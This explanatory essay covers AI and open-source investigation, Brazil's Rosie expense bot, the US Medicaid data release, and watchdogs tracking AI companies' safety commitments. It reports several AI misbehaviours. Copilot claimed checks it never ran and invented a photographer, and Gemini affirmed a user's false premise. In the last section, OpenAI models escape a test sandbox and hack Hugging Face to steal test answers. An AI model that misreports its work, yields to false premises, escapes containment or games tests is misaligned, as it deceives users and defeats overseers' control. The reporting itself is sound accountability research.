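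A reverse image search compares a picture with a database of images. Most of the chatbots searched for a written description of the picture, which may fit many others. One confused a kitchen damaged by an earthquake in Morocco with a shelled kitchen in Ukraine because both had partly collapsed ceilings. Early errors also led to mistakes in later steps. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed a "Venice Beach" T-shirt in a photograph of floods in Valencia and wrongly placed the flood in Venice. Given a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar, Microsoft's Copilot described a series of checks it had never run, then attributed the picture to a "John Smith" in Moscow.

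AI chatbots can also mistake fake footage for real. WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, describes its tests in the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt*. Staff generated fake security camera footage of the Gaza border, and ChatGPT suggested which crossings it might show without noticing that it was fake. The wording of a question also affected the answer. Google's Gemini correctly recognised a picture of a missile strike in Kyiv when the question was neutral, but when the user claimed to have read that it showed the Los Angeles fires, Gemini agreed and added supporting details.

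Developers have since replaced the models in the 2025 tests, so the scores are out of date. Two tests from August 2026 had mixed results for their successors, although both focused more on false claims and fake content than on locations. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reported that chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did better than search engines. AI summaries above search results did worse. But Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that several models gave misinformation about fake images and false claims circulating online.

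The difference may arise because state propaganda has often been debunked many times, so a chatbot can find plenty about it, while nothing has been written yet about a new fake. That can't be the whole explanation, because chatbots still gave Full Fact misinformation about claims it had already published articles on.

### Narrow tasks and open questions

The software that read the Damascus labels made mistakes, as the chatbots did, but a reviewer could see them by comparing the text with the label beside it on the screen. If each check takes half a minute, one person can check a thousand labels in little more than a working day. If a chatbot instead named the person in each of a thousand photographs, a reporter might have to check each answer by finding other pictures, phoning people and ruling out anyone who looks similar. At an hour each, that would take about six months of full-time work,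 and a reporter on a deadline would be tempted to trust the answers.

An open question also allows many more wrong answers. A program that reads a label can misread the name on it, but a chatbot asked "who is this?" may name an unrelated person from elsewhere on the web. In the Tow Center's test, the models were best at identifying locations, worse at dates and worst at the photographer, the only item that was a person's name. A leading question increases the danger because the user already has a suspect in mind. In Minneapolis, AI tools generated a fictitious face for a masked immigration agent, and people online attached an uninvolved man's name to it.

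Journalists at a GIJN conference in November 2025 said that "a prompt is not a methodology," because two reporters can type the same prompt and get different results. WITNESS makes a similar objection, since open-source investigators are supposed to publish steps that anyone can repeat. A newsroom can meet that standard with AI if the model only suggests where to look. For instance, if a chatbot suggests a street, an investigator can compare the buildings with satellite images and publish the comparison, so the finding doesn't depend on how the chatbot chose the street.

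Reviewing the records a model finds doesn't reveal the ones it missed. Arabic names have many English spellings, so a search of translated documents could overlook some pages about the colonel. For the same reason, the Implant Files total is a minimum. Missed records rarely cause a newsroom to name the wrong person, but they can leave a guilty official out of the story or a family without an answer.

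### Who decides what happens to a location

Bellingcat tested the chatbots on holiday photographs like those private individuals post every day. A model that can recognise a seaside town from a Ferris wheel can help investigators show where soldiers killed prisoners, but it can also help a violent man find the town where his former partner now lives. Both uses rely on the same kinds of visual clues and reasoning, and in the second case a correct answer may do more harm than a wrong one.

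In the Syrian investigations, the protection came from decisions people made before or after using the software. Reuters withheld the location of the grave and gave witnesses anonymity, NDR chose who received the lists of names, and SJAC redacted its memo. The codes call for this kind of care, but the translation and text-recognition tools would have worked just as well for someone who published everything.

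Keeping the Damascus files on the team's own machines protected the victims, since material uploaded to a commercial chatbot may be stored or exposed. It also prevented any AI company from seeing what the team was doing or refusing to help. This privacy helps journalists with leaked evidence, but it would equally help a stalker. The Decoder's *GeoVista brings open-source AI geolocation to near-parity with top commercial models* describes a freely available model, developed by Tencent and several Chinese universities, that works out where photographs were taken by zooming in on details and searching sites such as Instagram and Facebook. Its developers aimed to match Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

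## Tracing public money: Brazilian deputies' expenses and US Medicaid payments

The journalists who worked on the Syrian files decided who saw them and which names to print. There is often no such control over government spending records, because they are published for anyone to download, search and post about. In 2016, volunteers in Brazil began using such records to look for improper expense claims by members of congress. Ten years later, the US government invited the public to look for fraud in Medicaid payments. Both efforts relied on anomaly detection, the search for entries that differ sharply from comparable ones. Anomalies in the Brazilian records pointed to elected politicians, while those in the US records could point to a hospital, a home-care agency or a therapist working alone.

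### Rosie and the deputies' receipts

Deputies in the lower house of Brazil's congress can claim back the cost of meals, travel and other work expenses from a public allowance. *Rosie the Robot* (Cuducos and Córdova, 2019) puts the total for congress at more than 20,000 claims a month, which a government team processed largely by hand. The claims were public by law, but hardly anyone had time to read them.

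Operation Serenata de Amor built a program called Rosie to go through all the expense receipts. Rosie used machine-learning classifiers to produce a list of suspicious reimbursements. The project's three founders paid for the first few months through crowdfunding, and it became part of a civic innovation programme at Open Knowledge Brasil, a non-profit group.

Most of the tests were simple enough to explain to a deputy. The project looked for meals that cost far more than usual, spending over the allowance's limits, receipts from places too far apart to visit in one day, alcohol, overpriced car rentals, campaign costs, and suppliers with irregular company registrations. It found 13 meals claimed for one day, three lunches separated by 4,031 kilometres, and a beer in Las Vegas. Anyone who doubted these flags could check the dates and places on the receipts.

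Rosie also had a Twitter account that posted suspicious expense claims and named the deputies who had made them. A companion website listed the reimbursements, so readers could look at the underlying record. The deputies replied after the accusations were published, whereas journalism codes recommend seeking a reply first. Still, the posts concerned official conduct by office-holders, who had staff to find the receipts and an audience for their explanations.

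By January 2017, the project had analysed more than three million receipts and found about 8,000 suspicious ones. Its members filed 629 complaints with the lower house about 216 deputies. One deputy repaid 727 reais for the 13 meals. By the project's count, it had questioned about €800,600 of spending going back to 2009, and deputies had returned about €12,600. The difference is not a measure of how often Rosie was wrong, because a deputy could keep the money by giving a good explanation or by ignoring the complaint.

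The project later extended its work to the Senate. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, concludes that the technology worked but that its evidence was often insufficient for prosecutors to open a case. A receipt for an expensive lunch shows the price, but a prosecutor may also need to know who ate it and whether the deputy meant to cheat. Public attention waned, and Rosie is no longer active. Odilla's *From concerned citizens to civic bots* places such bots at the end of two decades in which Brazilians had audited their governments through local observatories, training in open data and street protest. Rosie could read expense records for these groups, but people still had to pursue each complaint after Rosie tweeted about it.

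### What each Medicaid row holds

Medicaid is the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. States run it, and the federal government pays much of the cost. On 13 February 2026, a team inside the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published data on payments to individual Medicaid providers from January 2018 to December 2024. The team came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting initiative. The file had more than 227 million rows and about 1.8 million provider numbers, according to *DOGE releases (then removes) Medicaid billing data to expand fraud oversight* (2026) by HFMA, an association of healthcare finance managers.

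*Over easy or undercooked?* (Davis and Livshen, 2026) explains that each row covers a unique combination of the provider that sent the bill, the provider that delivered the service, the procedure code and the month. The row gives the number of claims, the number of patients and the total paid. For example, a row might show that a clinic billed for 80 psychotherapy sessions that one therapist gave to 25 patients in March 2022, and was paid $8,000.

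Researchers previously needed federal approval to see Medicaid claims, and getting it was slow and expensive. The new file was free, but it left out inpatient hospital care, nursing homes and pharmacy prescriptions. Guyer, Herring and Nolan estimate in *Before You Cry ‘Fraud’* that it covered about a fifth of Medicaid spending. The file had no diagnoses, so nobody could use it to judge whether a patient had needed the treatment.

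Even the spending it did cover had gaps. Davis and Livshen compared Utah with Alaska in 2023. Utah had almost 200,000 more people on Medicaid, but the file showed its providers receiving about $704 million and Alaska's receiving $965 million. Private insurers manage Medicaid for most of Utah's patients and for none of Alaska's, so the file may have missed many payments made through them. Differences in prices and services could also explain part of the gap. A citizen who didn't know this might conclude that Alaska's doctors were overcharging.

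### Hiding small numbers

HHS removed every row with fewer than 12 claims, a method called small-cell suppression. Without it, the file might show that a rural doctor performed an unusual procedure on one patient in June, and a neighbour who knew who had visited the doctor that month could identify the patient. *Medicaid Provider Spending*, HHS's documentation for the file, gives this risk as the reason for the rule.

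The rule is based on the number of claims, however, and one patient can generate many. A home-care agency that visits the same person three times a week may file 12 claims in a month, and the row would stay in the file even though it describes a single patient. HHS used a stricter rule for two more Medicaid files that it announced in July 2026. According to Learn Laws' *CMS Unveils New Medicaid Data Assets to Enhance Transparency and Combat Fraud* (2026), it suppressed rows with fewer than 12 patients, which deals with this problem.

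Suppression also creates false anomalies. Suppose a therapist charges $100 a session and files 11 claims in April and 12 in May. The file shows nothing for April and $1,200 for May, so the therapist seems to have started billing in May. A family doctor with 40 claims spread evenly over five procedure codes has eight claims in each row and doesn't appear in the file at all, while a specialist with 40 claims under one code appears in full.

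The rule protects patients but does little to protect providers. It hides providers with very little business, but those with a steady practice appear in the file month after month.

### An invitation to find fraud

DOGE presented the file as a way for the public to catch criminals. Elon Musk, who had led DOGE, wrote that the level of fraud was now "easy to identify", according to Axios' *Musk declares victory with Medicaid data release*. DOGE claimed that people could easily have used the data to detect a large autism-diagnosis fraud in Minnesota. On the day of the release, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced financial rewards for whistleblowers, according to Schieber's (2026) *Trump Administration Drops Medicaid Data to Crackdown on Waste, Fraud, and Abuse*.

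People without programming skills could soon analyze the data too. Formula Bot's *Medicaid Provider Spending Data* offers a copy of the file alongside the company's AI analysis tool. A group called IPAK put another copy online that anyone with a Google account could search with typed prompts. Popular Rationalism's announcement, *IPAK Publishes Fully Queryable HHS Medicaid Provider Spending Archive*, warned users that their results could be misleading and suggested consulting someone who understood data analysis.

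That warning matters more when the software is good. If a user asks which home-care agencies grew fastest, a model can write and run the query and return the right list in seconds, but the user would be wrong to read it as a list of suspects.

*Anomalies in $1.09 Trillion of Medicaid Claims Data* was more selective. It looked for sudden rises in annual spending, surges in autism services, and unusually many claims per patient, and flagged only 12 of the 617,503 providers that had sent bills. A test that wrongly flagged 1% of honest providers would flag more than 6,000 of them.

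### Why an outlier is not fraud

A hypothetical town has four providers. Two are therapists who work alone, and each bills for 80 sessions a month at $100 each. The third is an agency that bills for 60 therapists with the same workload. The fourth is a clinic that gives a $40,000 infusion for a rare disease.

| Provider | Claims in a month | Paid per claim | Total paid | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
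| First therapist | 80 | $100 | $8,000 | All sessions took place |
| Second therapist | 80 | $100 | $8,000 | The therapist invented 20 sessions |
| Agency with 60 therapists | 4,800 | $100 | $480,000 | All sessions took place |
| Infusion clinic | 12 | $40,000 | $480,000 | All infusions took place |

A program that flags anyone paid more than ten times the usual $8,000 picks out the agency and the clinic. Both are honest, and the program misses the second therapist, so its precision and recall are both zero.

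A better analyst could clear the agency of suspicion by dividing its payments among the therapists who delivered the sessions, and the clinic by comparing it with others that give the same infusion. The first step doesn't always work, because the file lists some organisations as both the biller and the provider of the service. An analyst can't use either step to detect a therapist who made up sessions, because that therapist's row is identical to an honest therapist's. To detect made-up sessions, an investigator needs appointment records or patients who can say whether they attended.

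Payment per claim can also mislead when providers do the same work. Davis and Livshen point out that some providers put several dates of service on one claim, while others file a separate claim for each date. If two agencies each visit a patient 20 times at $100 a visit, one may show 20 claims of $100 and the other a single claim of $2,000. The file doesn't record the number of visits, so the second agency looks twenty times as expensive.

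### Anomalies that had an explanation

These problems affected real analyses of the file. *What Newly Released Medicaid Data Do and Don’t Tell Us* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, examines the government's own example of how to rank providers by spending. Ten of the top twenty providers were state or local government agencies, which administer Medicaid as well as deliver care.

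In New York, an analyst with a large following on X noticed nearly $4 billion in claims going to one Brooklyn postcode with just over 30,000 residents, and wrote that the implied spending per person "defies belief". When RealClearInvestigations, a US news site, asked about this, the analyst replied that the New York data had no fraud signals "in and of itself", and that agencies which handle billing centrally naturally stood out. State officials gave the same explanation, adding that the money then went to many different providers. The Brooklyn case is like that of the agency in the example above, but on a much larger scale.

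Growth in spending was harder to interpret. Schieber recounts that Open the Books, a group that tracks government spending, found that payments under one personal-care code rose from $9.6 billion in 2018 to almost $23.5 billion in 2024. Personal care means help with daily activities such as washing and dressing. It is a reasonable place to look for fraud because it often happens at home, where auditors can't easily see whether a visit took place. But Medicaid enrolment grew during the pandemic, and KFF notes that states also expanded access to long-term care and changed what they paid for it. The code can also cover anything from 15 minutes of help to a full day. The growth is a good reason to audit personal-care spending, but it is very weak evidence against any one agency.

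An independent project called AINPI tested how many false matches it could remove by comparing payment dates with exclusion dates. It searched the Medicaid file for 6,840 providers that the federal government currently bars from its programmes. AINPI's *Federally excluded providers paid by Medicaid (HHS spending dataset)* (2026) reports 1,180 matches, with payments of about $482 million. Only 12 of the 1,180 had received money after they were excluded, for a total of about $3.2 million, and the others had billed while they were still allowed to.

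The date check cut the first list from 1,180 names to 12, few enough for an auditor to investigate individually. If someone had posted the first list as evidence of illegal payments, its precision would have been about 1%. AINPI treats the 12 as candidates for an audit. However, it publishes its data for each state without notifying state agencies first, so they cannot correct errors before the public sees them.

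Professional investigators also follow many leads that never become cases. The insurers that manage Medicaid for the states can see individual claims, and in the 2025 fiscal year they sent nearly 6,000 suspected frauds to state investigators. Those referrals led to 1,134 open cases, or about one in five, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Long-Standing State-Based Efforts to Combat Fraud Against Medicaid Continue to Improve* (2026). An open case can still end with no finding of fraud. Someone who can see only monthly totals should expect a lower success rate.

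### From provider numbers to front doors

The original file identified providers only by number. The numbers come from a public federal registry that also contains names, addresses and specialties, so adding those details took little effort. Gigasheet (2026), a data company, added registry details to all 227 million rows. Formula Bot's copy has columns for a provider's first and last name. National Law Review's *DOGE's Attempt to Crowdsource Medicaid Fraud Scrutiny* (2026) describes another website that connected the payments to addresses and phone numbers, which made it easier for amateur investigators to call or visit providers.

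This is a very simple form of aggregation. Patients need a clinic's address, and taxpayers have an interest in how much it received. A map that combines the two and ranks each clinic by suspicion may also draw people who want to confront the staff.

One independent writer built such a map and gave every business a "priority rating" from low to critical. The writer described the ratings as triage and stressed that they were not accusations. RealClearInvestigations used the map to visit about half a dozen providers around New Orleans. It found only two open at the listed address, and one address was an empty building. This was useful reporting, since a company that has received millions of dollars should be possible to find. But businesses move, registries go out of date, and home-care workers work in other people's homes. The site printed the names of several companies and one owner, while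 acknowledging that it had no clear evidence of anything illegal.

Guyer and colleagues say the release also led amateur investigators to make "confident but often inaccurate" claims of fraud and waste, but they don't identify any provider who was wrongly accused. AcademyHealth, an association of health researchers, fears that people will target individual providers, such as those who offer gender-affirming care, but gives no example. Harassment of Medicaid providers because of this file is therefore plausible but undocumented. A small practice that received threatening calls might keep quiet about them, particularly if speaking up meant repeating the accusation.

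### Withdrawal and return

HHS took the file down within two weeks. By 27 February, its website listed the data as "temporarily unavailable while we make improvements", with no explanation of what needed improving. A copy stayed up on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, until sometime in March. By then other people had made their own copies, so HHS could no longer withdraw the file from circulation. IPAK advertised permanent access to an unmodified copy.

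The data is now officially public again. In April 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the HHS agency that oversees Medicaid, included it in a list of datasets it had made available. By June, HHS's *Open Data Platform* listed a single version of the file, dated 9 February. AINPI counted 238 million rows in the version with that date, about 11 million more than early users had found, so HHS may have changed the contents without giving the file a new version number. The two datasets announced in July add prescription drugs and records of when each provider was enrolled in Medicaid.

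CMS's *Notice of Public Data Asset Release* (2026) explains why the agency thinks publication is safe. CMS considered health privacy law and the confidentiality rules for addiction treatment, and decided that the data did not expose patients or trade secrets. The notice doesn't discuss whether a clinician who works alone has any privacy interest in the figures.

### The case for publishing

Officials can't examine every Medicaid payment, and outsiders sometimes notice what they miss. Schieber quotes a health policy analyst who recalled that Texas once spent more Medicaid money on braces for poor children than all other states combined, and that a local television station spotted this before state or federal officials did. The analyst thought open data might have revealed it sooner. The first clue was a statewide total, so nobody needed a dentist's name to see that something was wrong.

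The US False Claims Act also lets private citizens act on what they find by suing a company for defrauding the government, and they keep a share of any money recovered. The complaint stays sealed at first while the Justice Department investigates, which is much safer for an innocent provider than a public accusation on X. However, the Act restricts suits based on facts that are already public unless the person suing has independent knowledge of the fraud. Someone who has only the Medicaid file may therefore have no case, while a bookkeeper who has seen false invoices could use the file to estimate the scale of a scheme.

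The government already has at least as much information as the public. Fox News reports that the Justice Department's health fraud unit has had its own data analytics team since 2017 and already looks for "outlier" providers. Prosecutors can also obtain individual claims and medical records. The data release lets more people look, including reporters who know their town and may recognise an address as a vacant lot. It also gives officials more tips to sort through, many of them prompted by centralised billing or suppressed rows.

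### People who are also businesses

Better documentation could partly address the objections about missing context by explaining the gaps and showing users how to compare like with like. Sole practitioners are a harder problem, because each is both a business that receives public money and a person with a private life.

For a therapist working alone, the file shows roughly what one person earned from Medicaid each month and how many patients came, whereas a hospital's payments describe an institution. If the therapist practises from home, the registry may also list their home address. The payments are a proper subject for accountability research because they concern official dealings with a public programme. But publishing them with a name, phone number and suspicion score exposes the therapist to much of the scrutiny a politician faces, though the therapist has no press office and did not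 choose to seek public attention. Some therapists may leave Medicaid as a result, as AcademyHealth warns, and their patients would then have fewer places to go.

The registry distinguishes individuals from organisations, and Formula Bot's copy has a column for this. A search tool could use that column to show organisations by name and individuals only by number until a user had a specific reason to look one up. Anyone could still consult the registry, and some one-person practices are registered as companies, so they would still appear by name. But the tool would deter casual searches, as company registers do when they require users to give a reason. A request for the most suspicious providers in a town would no longer return a list of named individuals.

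### Auditing the auditors

In May 2026, HHS told all 50 governors that it would use "next-generation AI analytical tools" to look for persistent failures by states to comply with fraud audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s HHS Taps AI to Up Pressure on States Over Medicaid Fraud* (2026). A state with overdue audits or unresolved findings could lose payments.

This kind of search suits a model better than looking for suspicious therapists. Whether a state filed its audit on time can be checked against a deadline and a document, and a wrong answer is easy to correct. The state has lawyers and auditors who can reply, and the result doesn't need to name any private person. HHS is still trying to find individual providers, though. A month earlier, CMS had launched a "Medicaid Fraud War Room" that uses data analytics to identify high-risk providers and develop leads, according to its *Medicaid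 Fraud War Room Fast Facts*.

Mistakes and political bias can still do harm when the target is an institution. In February, the administration withheld almost $260 million in Medicaid funding from Minnesota over claims that it called unsupported or potentially fraudulent, or that involved people without a satisfactory immigration status. The governor called it a "campaign of retribution", and the state sued. KFF's *What to Know About Recent Federal Actions Involving State Medicaid Program Integrity* (2026) leaves open which states the administration will focus on next. If an AI tool wrongly reports that a state has ignored its audits, the state can contest the finding, but patients may lose services while it does. An outside group could reduce that risk by running the same compliance check on all 50 states and publishing the results, so that everyone could see whether HHS was punishing the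 worst offenders or its political opponents.

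## Tracking whether AI companies keep their safety commitments

Outsiders can sometimes check AI companies' safety promises against public records, just as they can easily prove an audit was missed by comparing its deadline with the filing record. Many large developers have published safety frameworks, which list the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the company would then adopt. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these frameworks, eight of which set conditions for halting a model's development.

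Many of the promises go back to a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies voluntarily pledged to the British and South Korean governments that they would adopt such policies by 10 February 2025. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 law has required large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

### From a promise to a verdict

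The Midas Project, a US watchdog group, runs two public trackers. The Seoul Commitment Tracker grades the companies that signed the pledge, while Watchtower records changes to safety policies and apparent violations of them. Tracking a commitment takes six steps:

1. Record the promise in its exact words and save a copy.
2. Establish when it took effect and what conditions apply.
3. Watch the text for changes.
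4. Compare the text with what the company did.
5. Ask the company to reply.
6. Publish a verdict, with the evidence and the reply.

The Seoul pledge was fairly easy to check, since anyone could see whether a company had published a policy by the deadline. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) reported that ten of the sixteen companies had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-minus. The grades partly reflect the group's opinion of the policies, and it found every company's risk thresholds vague. Readers who think a grade is too harsh can still use the findings about what each company published.

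Inviting companies to reply is fair to them, and their replies can also supply evidence. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of experts to grade companies using public material and a survey. Fortune (2025) reported that five of eight companies answered the survey for one edition. The panel had to grade the other three on what they had chosen to publish, so it could easily have missed safeguards they kept private.

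### What software can detect

Software is already good at detecting changes to companies' documents. Open Terms Archive's *Generative AI Contrib*, a volunteer-run collection, checked 141 documents from 48 generative AI services twice a day between September 2023 and December 2025. With copies that frequent, a researcher can date an edit to within about twelve hours and see what a company had promised on the day it released a model.

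Deciding whether a change matters is harder than detecting it. In August 2026, the automated tracker ConductAtlas (2026) logged an update to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, but only the featured articles on the web page had changed. The tracker rated the update as low severity, but its summary still stated that the framework "now leads with" a different article. A reporter who relied on that summary could have wrongly accused OpenAI of rewriting the policy. eric-mc2's *Terms of Service Tracker* describes a personal project that also rates the significance of the changes it detects.

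Watchtower's published findings depend on much more interpretation. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, sets out several of them. It describes comparing frameworks with safety reports and test scores, and asking companies questions, but does not mention using language models.

A language model could help with much of that reading, but its verdicts would need checking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, describes a test of a similar task. OpenAI uses a monitoring model to judge whether messages fall into the risky categories of its cybersecurity policy. On deliberately difficult examples, the monitor caught 77.8% of the risky user messages and 88.8% of the risky answers. Its precision was only 37.1% for user messages and 24.1% for answers, so about three in four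 of the answers it flagged were acceptable. OpenAI had accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer risky messages.

That trade-off makes sense for a filter whose mistakes inconvenience a user, but a tracker with the same precision would publish mostly false accusations. Judging a company also differs from judging a message because the relevant conduct may stretch over months, and the company may never have released the decisive document. It is safer to have a model find the clauses that apply to a new release and a person read them in full.

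### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Chief executive Sam Altman posted on X that it was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity on its Preparedness Framework (Fortune, 2026). According to the system card, however, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but treated it as High because it couldn't rule this out.

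A High rating brings obligations. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets them out in a table, which reads roughly as follows for cybersecurity:

| Column | Content for a High rating |
|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations |
| Associated risk | More cyberattacks; also, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that could escape OpenAI's controls |
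| Safeguards | Security controls; protection against misuse for external deployment; protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment |

Misalignment here means that a model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself elsewhere. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction.

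The Midas Project argued that the High rating alone triggered the misalignment safeguards, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. The safeguards column supports the first claim, because it contains other conditions, such as "for large-scale internal deployment", and OpenAI could have added one about autonomy.

OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown. The risk column supports this reading because it describes a model escaping control only in combination with such autonomy. The safeguards column is also headed "risk-specific", and a model has little need for safeguards against a risk it doesn't pose. In a note near the end of the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous and would clarify its intended meaning in future versions.

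Outsiders disagreed about whether the wording was ambiguous. According to Gallagher, two commentators on AI safety, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that it wasn't. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written by another tracker, AI Lab Watch, when the policy came out in April 2025, listed the misalignment safeguards as "probably" required for a High cybersecurity rating. A footnote added that they might apply only to models that also had long-range autonomy. This is good evidence that OpenAI did not invent the ambiguity to excuse a release, but also that OpenAI had plenty of time to fix the sentence, since the problem had been public for ten months before the dispute.

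Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to know whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of computer terminal tasks. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI said that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

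OpenAI assumed that the model had High cybersecurity capability because it couldn't rule this out, but it assumed that the model lacked enough autonomy to matter even though it couldn't measure autonomy well. According to the system card, a US government testing centre saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. That falls short of an undirected attack, but it is a reason for OpenAI to have been as cautious about autonomy as about hacking.

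OpenAI did have some protection. It had been monitoring internal use of its coding models, including GPT-5.3-Codex, for five months. But the monitoring took place after the model had acted, and OpenAI conceded that it would not have been adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards.

The Midas Project's reading of the safeguards column is better than OpenAI's, though OpenAI's is possible. The group's stronger criticism is that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing a model to which it might apply. OpenAI instead published its interpretation in the same document that announced the High rating, which was a poor way to handle the commitment even if OpenAI didn't violate it.

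OpenAI denied the claim that it had violated SB 53, saying it was "confident in our compliance." The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Fortune changed its story on the day it appeared, moving OpenAI's denial higher and rewriting the headline to make clear that the company disputed the claim.

### When the models did act on their own

The argument resumed in July 2026, after two OpenAI models used a previously unknown security flaw to escape a closed test environment and reach the internet. They then hacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models...* (2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asking where the safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy.

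Johnston also thought the models had reached Critical, the level above High. At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. One way for a model to reach Critical is to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston acknowledged that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough. A model can also qualify by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal, and severity is not part of that test. People could still dispute how new the attack was and how well Hugging Face had defended itself.

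OpenAI didn't tell Fortune whether the models had met the Critical standard. It said it was reviewing the incident with external advisers and would publish a technical report. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, gave a fuller account of the company's safeguards. OpenAI's earlier monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training or test run in which models used tools. Under the new system, staff are expected to stop the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

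The same post disclosed that OpenAI had determined on 7 August that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical. The company had paused one form of training on its newest models for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. Some Astra training continued under stricter security. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating.

OpenAI's duty to halt ends once it has specified adequate safeguards, so whether this satisfied the promise depends on when it had done so. The August post describes the company defining new security requirements over several weeks, but doesn't give the date they were complete. A tracker would need to ask OpenAI for that date before concluding that it had kept or broken the promise.

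### Google, xAI and Anthropic

The Midas Project's case against Google depends on what counts as a new model. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer reasoning. The updated version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new risk evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that further safety evaluations had cleared the model for launch.

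Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week later with separate safety documentation. The Midas Project infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model. The timing and the large improvement in performance make that plausible but don't prove it, and Google's first answer contradicts it. If Google ran further evaluations before the launch, the remaining complaint is that it didn't publish them, which is less serious than releasing an untested model.

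In its August 2025 framework, Elon Musk's xAI made a promise that was much easier to test. It said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. In *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, which cites AI Lab Watch, Drew concluded from company documents that xAI had violated the policy.

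A numerical limit leaves less room for argument, but it can encourage a company to aim just below it. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", which would mean that the model lied 51% of the time and failed. But the article also places the model just below the threshold, so 49% must be the rate of lying. Another researcher, or a language model, could wrongly report that Grok failed by copying the phrase without checking it.

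In February 2026, Anthropic removed its core commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

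A company that openly changes a voluntary policy has not necessarily violated it. But a tracker has to keep old versions of Anthropic's policy, because comparing the company's conduct only with the current text would miss the most important development, which is the change itself. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the expert panel behind the Future of Life Institute's ratings found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. The panel called this "moving the goalposts". Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) adds that companies' frameworks have become more complete but sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules on who decides.

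Trackers also have to record which document is legally binding. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, less detailed policy for complying with it. The Midas Project objects that this left the company's detailed commitments uncovered by the law. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) likewise published a separate document on how it meets Californian and European rules, while calling the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach. A company can therefore comply with the policy it wrote for regulators without meeting the commitments it promotes publicly.

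The Midas Project both tracks compliance and campaigns for stricter standards, and Gallagher uses these cases to argue that companies should not write their own rules. The findings may still be right, but this advocacy is a good reason to publish the disputed clauses beside each verdict, so that anyone can check whether the group has read them fairly.

### Reviews with access to internal material

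Public documents can't show whether a safeguard works. METR's two reviews of Anthropic in autumn 2026 drew on material the company had not published. In October, METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples missing from the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a tracker relying on the published report could have judged the company too favourably.

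In its November review, METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. It also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Five days after the review, the company declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

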